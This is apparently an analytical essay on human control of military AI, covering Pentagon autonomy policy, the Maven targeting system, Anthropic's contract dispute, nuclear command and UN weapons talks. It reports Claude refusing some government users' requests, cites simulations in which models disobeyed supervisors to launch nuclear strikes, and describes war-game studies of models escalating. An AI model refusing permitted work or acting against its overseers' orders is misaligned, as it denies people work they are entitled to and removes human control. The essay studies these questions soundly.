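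Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked six questions and requested answers by June 26. He wanted to know how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons, or targets recommended by AI, from causing attacks on American troops. He also raised a less familiar danger, that an enemy might trick a hastily deployed weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases and airspace to US forces. This danger is a purely military reason for the reviews, since a weapon that an enemy can manipulate is a liability to whoever deploys it.

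Gallego had received no reply by the following week, when he spoke to a reporter for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But a defense official told NOTUS that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that Directive 3000.09 maintains this. The directive does not guarantee this. Two of its three categories consist of weapons that select and attack targets without an operator's approval, and officials use its reviews to decide when the forces may have them. The official may have described current practice correctly, but the department can change that practice without changing the directive.

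The 90-day deadline passed on September 3, 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The latest available account, from Just Security on July 24, described the update as still pending, and no new text appears to be public. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a rewrite, because the military wants reliable weapons. The military's desire for reliability discourages careless delegation, since a commander has little use for a drone that might attack her own troops. It does less to limit delegation that works well, which is the kind that leads people to hand over more decisions.

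### The attempt to write the rule into law

Horowitz also thought that Congress could usefully require a human role in decisions to use force. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do this in its draft of the defense act for fiscal 2027, which it finished on June 10. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang 2026) describes a framework that would turn much of the directive into law. The text came largely from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

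The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific duties. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, end an attack and take manual control if something fails. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which would help investigators reconstruct a mistaken strike. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. A separate clause would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

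None of this is a ban, and the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Enforcement might be weak, since the draft relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two thirds. Basumallik and colleagues note that the draft does not address the waiver. If the draft became law, lawyers would have to work out whether the deputy secretary could still waive the reviews.

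The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It would allow a year for a new directive and require procedures to identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. Liang wrote in the July/August issue that the Senate provisions faced an uncertain path through Congress. No later information is available, so it is unknown whether they survived in a final bill. Putting the rules in a statute matters because a defense secretary who finds the directive inconvenient can change it and tell Congress afterwards, but would need Congress's agreement to change a statute.

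### A command built for autonomous warfare

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been creating an organization to expand the use of these weapons. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it will combine procurement with military operations, so that troops and engineers can quickly adapt drones using what they learn in combat. Each military department will also create career paths for specialists in autonomy.

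The planning team's November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin work. A new command of this type needs legislation, and the planners intend to consult Congress by the end of December. But Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that if the legislation does not come, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

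Directive 3000.09 applies to every part of the department, so it would bind the new command too. But the two will be hard to reconcile, because the command is meant to change weapons quickly and the directive requires new reviews whenever a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. If engineers update a drone's software every few weeks, the senior officials must either review it constantly or decide that most changes are not substantial. The second choice would let a weapon become very different from the one they approved, through a series of updates that each looked minor.

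### Maven and the time to say no

The directive is about weapons, but the clearest recent test of human approval involves software that finds targets for them. The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose what to strike. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reports that the Pentagon made Maven a formal program with its own place in the budget process in March 2026.

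By then Maven was being used in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one about every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone had to decide whether each target was legitimate.

The figure does not show that, because many people can review targets at the same time. Suppose *N* reviewers each work *H* hours, and *k* of them must check each of *T* targets. The average time a reviewer can spend on a target is *NH*/(*kT*). If 60 reviewers work 12 hours each and 1,000 targets need one check each, a reviewer has about 43 minutes per target. If three people must check every target, each person has about 14 minutes per target. With six reviewers and one check per target, it is a little over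 four minutes. The number of reviewers is not public.

How long reviewers spent on each target is also uncertain. Planners may have approved many of the targets before the war began, perhaps after weeks of study, but a reviewer may have had much less time than the average for a target that appeared during the day. The rate of strikes shows how much reviewing the war required, but not how well anyone did it. Judging that would require knowing how often reviewers rejected Maven's suggestions and how many bad suggestions they missed. The Pentagon could measure how many they miss in exercises by slipping known false targets into the queue, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

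### The school in Minab

In the first days of the war, a US strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to NOTUS, the school was listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. Newsweek describes press accounts, sourced to US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by November 26.

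Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported that month.

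The three explanations in the press point to different failures of human approval. If the problem was old data, a slower review might not have helped. A reviewer who sees only a file that labels a building as military will probably approve the target as readily after five minutes as after five seconds. To use her formal authority to refuse, she needs recent images or a colleague who knows the town.

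Ignored warnings would be a different failure, because somebody would have had the right information but been unable to change the outcome. Reliance on AI would suggest automation bias. Palantir's denial is compatible with the first explanation, since software can work as designed on a record that nobody has corrected. The denial is harder to reconcile with reliance on AI, although people can trust a system too much even when it works properly. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right or how much AI contributed.

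### Why software that only recommends escapes the rule

Directive 3000.09 would not have required the senior officials to review Maven, whatever went wrong in Minab. The directive covers weapon systems and explicitly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, and Maven produces a list of targets but does not fire anything.

Even if lawyers instead treated the software and the missiles it directs as a single weapon, that weapon would still be semi-autonomous as long as an officer selected each target from the list. The directive expressly allows semi-autonomous weapons to find possible targets and rank them for an operator, and exempts them from senior review. The classification depends only on the officer's formal authority to select targets, so it would stay the same even if she accepted every recommendation and the machine had most of the real authority over whom to attack.

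CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, as well as the drone that carries the explosives. This would apply the existing test to more systems without changing it. The definition would cover a future system that sent out drones on its own, but not one that makes a recommendation and waits for a click, because the click is a human intervention.

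The House committee's draft goes further. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would require rules for AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. That wording would cover software that influences a decision even when a person takes the last step. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called it a "big change". He explained that military planning normally involves many specialists who check one another's work. When an AI system does their work, those checks disappear, and it is almost impossible to see how the system reached its answer. The officer who makes the final decision then has to check more of the work with fewer people to help.

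A broad rule has drawbacks too. Much military software, including maps and weather forecasts, influences the use of force in some way, and three senior officials cannot review it all. The US government has also argued that identifying targets automatically can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, favors oversight by Congress but worries that restrictions will stay in place after the technology has improved.

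The House draft would leave most of these choices to the Pentagon. Its strictest requirement is that the department be able to name the people responsible for each use of force. This would make it easier to hold an officer accountable for a strike on a school, but to prevent the strike, she would also need a way to find out that the building was a school.

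## Anthropic's contract limits and the US government

A supplier can also limit what armed forces hand over to AI by refusing to sell its system for certain uses. Anthropic did this with the Pentagon, which responded by trying to exclude the company from all military work. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon could do so.

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company gave them looser terms than its ordinary customers, for example by permitting offensive cyber operations, but it always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

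These limits were narrower than the fight over them suggests, since they did not cover software that only recommends targets, such as Maven. Anthropic also had no way to enforce them and might never have learned of a violation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company could not see what the military asked its models to do, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

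### The demand for "any lawful use"

In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now resisting a department-wide policy. Under that wording, the only limits are the government's own, such as Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

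Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said he would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

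The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on March 3, and within days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

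### Why the government objected

A supplier that decides which lawful operations its product may support holds political power without answering to the public, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. People who like Anthropic's two exclusions might object if a supplier kept its AI out of a war they thought just. Amodei himself accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

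Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that armed forces need to know in advance what their equipment will do, and cannot know this if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had offered in December to consider exceptions if officials called the company in real time. That would have worked like the Pentagon's own waiver for urgent need, except that a company would have granted it, and a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a supplier to respond.

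The government also argued that Anthropic's influence over its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles it wrote, so customers get the company's judgments along with the model's skills. Park describes this kind of vendor authority in companies that buy AI advice. Claude had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Similar refusals during a battle could lead to deaths.

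### Why Anthropic refused

Amodei argued that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but it did not accept. A model's developer has seen it fail in ways that a customer may not have, which is a good reason to listen when the developer warns against a use. However, Anthropic would also have decided when its models had become reliable enough.

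On surveillance, he argued that the law lags behind the technology. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Scattered records reveal little on their own, but AI can now combine them automatically for a whole population. A contract that allows every lawful use therefore allows this kind of surveillance, which legislators may never have considered.

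The surveillance argument is likely to outlast the one about weapons, because better models would remove the worry about reliability in weapons but make mass surveillance easier. The surveillance argument is still a case for Congress to change the law, and a company's contract is a poor substitute for legislation.

The principle that elected leaders command the military doesn't oblige a company to sell them everything they want. The government's case is strong against a supplier that interferes in operations under way, but much weaker against one that states its terms beforehand and is willing to leave. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But leaving takes time once a military depends on the product. Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk and still required it to keep providing Claude for up to six months.

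### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two laws with different routes for appeal. A federal court in California heard the challenge to one designation and to the wider bans. Challenges to designations under the other law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
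|---|---|---|
| **Law** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| **Who poses the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology |
| **Did Anthropic qualify?** | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| **Why the government acted** | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

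In California, Judge Lin found that the government had almost no evidence of danger. Its case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin did not think officials had behaved as if they feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here." By April, officials were also discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model for cybersecurity.

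Lin concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. She also rejected the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with the company. But she stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit gave more weight to Anthropic's control over how it trains its models. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, noted that trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The majority considered this enough reason for the Pentagon to doubt that Claude would work when needed. Lin had found that the same dispute amounted to a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive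 to another software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation.

On free speech, Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's main argument, which is about timing. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years when the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the Pentagon acted against the company only when negotiations failed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not decide the free speech question.

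The timing is good evidence that the contract caused the break, but it explains less well why the government went so far. In May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Refusing a contract term is a reason to lose the contract, but it hardly justifies forbidding a shipbuilder from using Claude for its payroll. The wider ban troubled the appeals court less because the court was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

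The majority's reading of the law could affect almost any leading AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests and so could give the Pentagon grounds for the same doubt. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records show that it had other threats in mind.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Until it does,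 the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under the second law, even though it lost in California under the first.

### What OpenAI and other rivals accepted

At the meeting in February, Hegseth told Amodei that many other Pentagon suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Yet OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused.

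The contract's clause on weapons adds little to the government's own rules. It forbids OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause may permit much of what Anthropic wanted to exclude. OpenAI says the contract is tied to the laws and policies of early 2026, so later changes could not loosen it. The published text gives a date for the directive's testing requirements, but not for the policies on human control.

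OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the system. Its models run only in the cloud, under filters it controls and can update, and its own security-cleared staff work alongside the military. It argues that an autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon. Cloud-only access is a real obstacle for a drone that has to fly through jamming, but a weapon with a reliable data link could perhaps take instructions from the cloud.

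These arrangements give OpenAI more power to interfere with its models in use than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon seems to have cared more about who had the formal right to decide, which OpenAI's contract left with the government, than about whether a supplier could change its AI during a war. If such changes had been its main fear, OpenAI should have worried it more than Anthropic did.

OpenAI got firmer terms on surveillance. On March 2 it added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data that the government buys, the gap Amodei had described. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. But outsiders cannot check whether the Pentagon respects these terms, a complaint The Intercept (2026) made about the original deal.

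By May, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, had also agreed to "any lawful use" (Curry, 2026, *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*). Senator Warren's office (2026) counted eight companies with agreements for classified networks, and complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the safeguards in their contracts or how it used their tools. The Pentagon therefore had replacements for Claude, but it is unclear how much of Claude's work they have taken over. The 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed in early September.

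### A limit that one company holds alone

Anthropic never agreed to sell Claude for the two uses, but the Pentagon could still hand such work to AI by buying from a competitor. In the game with two rivals, a regulator can preserve a limit by penalising whoever breaks it, whereas here the government was the customer and penalised the company that kept the limit. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, far more than the Pentagon contract was worth.

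Winning in court would reduce that penalty but would not restore the limit's effect, because even under Lin's ruling the Pentagon can choose to buy only from suppliers that accept its terms. A final victory for Anthropic would still make it safer for the next company to refuse those terms, while a defeat would give every supplier a reason to agree quietly.

One company's refusal can still influence others. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms four days after Amodei published his objections, although there is no proof that he caused the change. Liang attributes the wave of Senate bills on military AI to growing unease about the administration's new policies, and the dispute had made one of those policies widely known. If Congress wrote the two exclusions into law, they would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

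Suppliers could achieve something similar by refusing together. OpenAI wrote that several leading AI companies broadly share its objections to these uses, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If those companies had all insisted on the same exclusions, the Pentagon would have found it much harder to replace Claude. It could still have turned to a less scrupulous supplier with a weaker model, or used the Defense Production Act. But Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and officials wanted Mythos within weeks of blacklisting Anthropic, which suggests that the government would make some concessions to get the best models. A company that refuses alone has that bargaining power only while its rivals' models are clearly worse.

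## Nuclear launch and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

A government that restricts its own weapons, like a company that refuses a contract alone, can't stop its rivals from going ahead. An agreement among the rivals would remove that problem. Most nuclear powers have endorsed human control over nuclear launch, but 13 years of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have produced only a plan to continue the talks.

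### What the nuclear powers have promised

When President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary of the meeting included the same point.

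That one sentence is the whole agreement. It is a political statement in a summary of a conversation, not a treaty, and it has no definitions, inspections or penalties. Biden left office two months later, and the statement does not legally bind his successors. Other governments have made similar promises. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

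The defense act for fiscal 2025 put a version of the promise into US law. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A president cannot repeal this without Congress. However, the section states a policy rather than a prohibition, sets no penalty and requires no reports. It protects the steps that follow a president's decision but does not address how the president reaches it.

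The Senate committee's draft defense act for fiscal 2027 is stricter. Liang reports that it would categorically forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". If it became law, it would bind the US military but not Russia or China. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

All three texts allow AI in warning, targeting and advice. The 2025 act encourages some of these uses, saying in the same section that AI could strengthen early warning networks and make planning more efficient. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision is meant to ensure a human gives the final authorization, while AI may assist with warning and communications. The Pentagon also has a strategy for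 linking sensors and commanders across all its forces, with AI interpreting the incoming information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that the strategy includes connecting nuclear command and communications to this network.

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a president might have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. The president would know little beyond what the warning system reports, and would choose from options that others had prepared. If AI systems interpret the sensor data, select the targets and recommend a response, the president still has the formal authority to launch but may lose much of the control over the decision.

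### What Petrov could add

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet officer named Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to report attacks to his superiors, and he told them this was a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar had found nothing. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

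A simple calculation shows why his doubts were reasonable. Suppose that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, an alarm is about 100 times more likely to be false than real. If a severe crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 1,000, the same alarm is about as likely to be real as false. The sensor readings might be the same in both cases, so an officer who looks only at them cannot tell how likely the alarm is to be real.

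Engineers could build this calculation into software, along with a rule that five missiles are too few for a real attack. But they would have to think of the rule beforehand, whereas Petrov could use a consideration nobody had written down. He could also check the satellite data against a separate source. An officer who received satellite and radar data through a single AI system might have no independent way to check it.

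The Petrov case is weaker evidence than is often assumed. Nobody knows whether his report prevented a war, because he could not launch anything and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation anyway. A more obedient officer might also have passed the alarm on. A human decision adds safety only if the person has a reason to doubt the machine and feels free to act on that doubt.

### Why the Soviet Union built Perimeter

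Soviet leaders had a reason to automate part of the process anyway. They feared that a US attack could kill them before they ordered retaliation, and that this might tempt the United States to attack. In 1985 they put into service a system called Perimeter to ensure that the Soviet Union could still retaliate.

David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how the Soviet system Perimeter worked. Leaders would activate it during a crisis. It would monitor for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as tremors, flashes and radiation, and check whether it could still communicate with the military leadership. If it detected explosions and could not reach the leadership, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. On their order, special rockets would fly across the country and transmit launch commands to the surviving missiles. The Soviet Union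 also considered a fully automatic version without the officers, but did not build it.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could wait, because retaliation would follow even if the attack killed him. On this argument, automating retaliation gives people more time to judge a warning, which is what Petrov needed. But Perimeter also created a danger, because a nuclear accident during a communications failure might look like an attack. The officers in the bunker would have had few ways to tell the difference, so their approval could have been a formality.

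Perimeter is compatible with a promise of human control, since a leader has to activate it and officers have to give the order. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still in service.

### Language models in simulated crises

Several recent experiments test what advice language models might give in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, so it took a side 14 times. The table shows how many of those 14 times it reached each level.

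| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a drastic nuclear step the model had already chosen. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, but none ever did, even when losing.

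Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. A real nuclear crisis would put a president under severe time pressure, so a model that seems restrained in tests without deadlines might advise very differently in a real crisis. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne could not fully separate the two effects. Every game produced a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat the crisis as a contest.

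Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, ran a much larger test with a simpler task. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, and asked eight models to choose from a short list of responses. They varied which country the model advised, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats to use them made up between 8% and 22% of answers, depending on the model.

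These results look much less alarming than Payne's, partly because the researchers counted different things. Payne counted games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once, and his games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2% chance of choosing nuclear use in each turn would do so at least once in 1 − 0.98<sup>16</sup>, or about 28%, of 16-turn games. Payne's rates were between 64% and 86%, so repetition explains only part of the gap. His models also faced an opponent that was escalating.

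The models were also inconsistent, which is a more practical problem for a president. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. An adviser who asked once would get one recommendation and a reason for it, with no sign that asking again might produce the opposite.

The models' answers also varied by country, with a nuclear option chosen 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. That may partly reflect real differences in policy, since some states threaten to use nuclear weapons early to deter a conventional attack.

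Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and their models could not ask for more information or suggest calling an ally. An armed force would also configure a model for its own purposes, which could make it better or worse. The researchers cite an earlier war game between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. These findings show that the choice of model, and even chance, could affect the advice a president receives, which the Senate's ban would not prevent. They do not show that a model's advice would cause a nuclear war.

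The ban would address a different danger, that a model could launch a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders. A model that only gives advice cannot do this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which models disobeyed a supervisor in this way.

### How Geneva reduced a treaty to an "instrument"

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The convention can still produce strict rules, as it did in 1995, when its members banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had come to depend on them. But it has adopted no new law regulating weapons in the past 30 years, according to the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's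 *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

The members agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and a conference in Geneva in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. On the opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026). Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push and wanted negotiations to finish within a year. In October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, had called for a strict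 negotiating mandate.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says the US government largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls under existing humanitarian law. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the resistance to a wish for a freer hand in developing these weapons. Both accounts can be true, because existing law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, but a state that relies on its own controls can also relax them, as the Pentagon can with Directive 3000.09.

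Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft's wording changed over the final night. He works for a group that wants a treaty, but his account is the most detailed available. On Friday afternoon, the draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a kind of treaty. Supporters then made repeated concessions to win over Russia and the United States. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the text proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected both to negotiating and to the mention of prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m., the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

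The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. It does not specify whether that instrument will be a binding treaty or a non-binding declaration, and the consensus rule lets any opponent block a binding text at the end. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). It is a step forward because it gives the members a text to draft and a deadline, but it does not yet limit any weapon.

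### Autonomous strikes in Ukraine

Meanwhile, armed forces have begun to use the weapons that a treaty might have restricted. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two cases in Ukraine. In one, about two years before the Geneva conference, a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people killed by fully autonomous drones. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI identified the targets. People had chosen the area, and he said they knew everything in it would be dead.

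In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Forensic analysis showed that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with an Nvidia chip that anyone can buy.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing law handles such a case badly, because the operators chose a kind of target and did not intend these deaths. Others hold that commanders remain responsible for whatever they launch. That view fits the Zaporizhzhia strike fairly well, since the operators knew they were sending an unsupervised drone to blow up fuel where civilians might be. It is less convincing if a weapon behaves in a way its commander could not have foreseen. It is also unclear whether a human pilot would have avoided the building.

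These are isolated cases, and ABC News reports that use was not widespread by November 2026. The account of the Bakhmut attack also relies largely on a manufacturer's claims. But the July drone shows that an army can build such a weapon with ordinary commercial parts.

### Why one limit was easier to accept

States could endorse human control of nuclear launch one or two at a time. Biden and Xi were able to make their statement even though North Korea stayed silent, whereas Russia's objections in Geneva weakened the text for all 128 members. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but dozens of states and many private companies could make autonomous drones, so a state that gives up such drones has to worry about far more potential rivals than one that keeps nuclear launch under human control.

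The larger difference is how much each side gives up by keeping the limit. In the game with two rivals, each firm gained by delegating, so both kept the limit only when there was a penalty for breaking it. If each side did better by holding back, whatever its rival did, both would keep the limit without a regulator. Nuclear launch seems closer to this second case. A state whose computer launches by mistake may be destroyed in return, and it gains little from the extra speed if enough of its missiles can survive an attack. The nuclear promise is therefore weak evidence that rivals will keep a limit when they would gain by delegating. Perimeter suggests that leaders might be tempted to loosen even this limit if they feared that an attack would kill them before they could respond.

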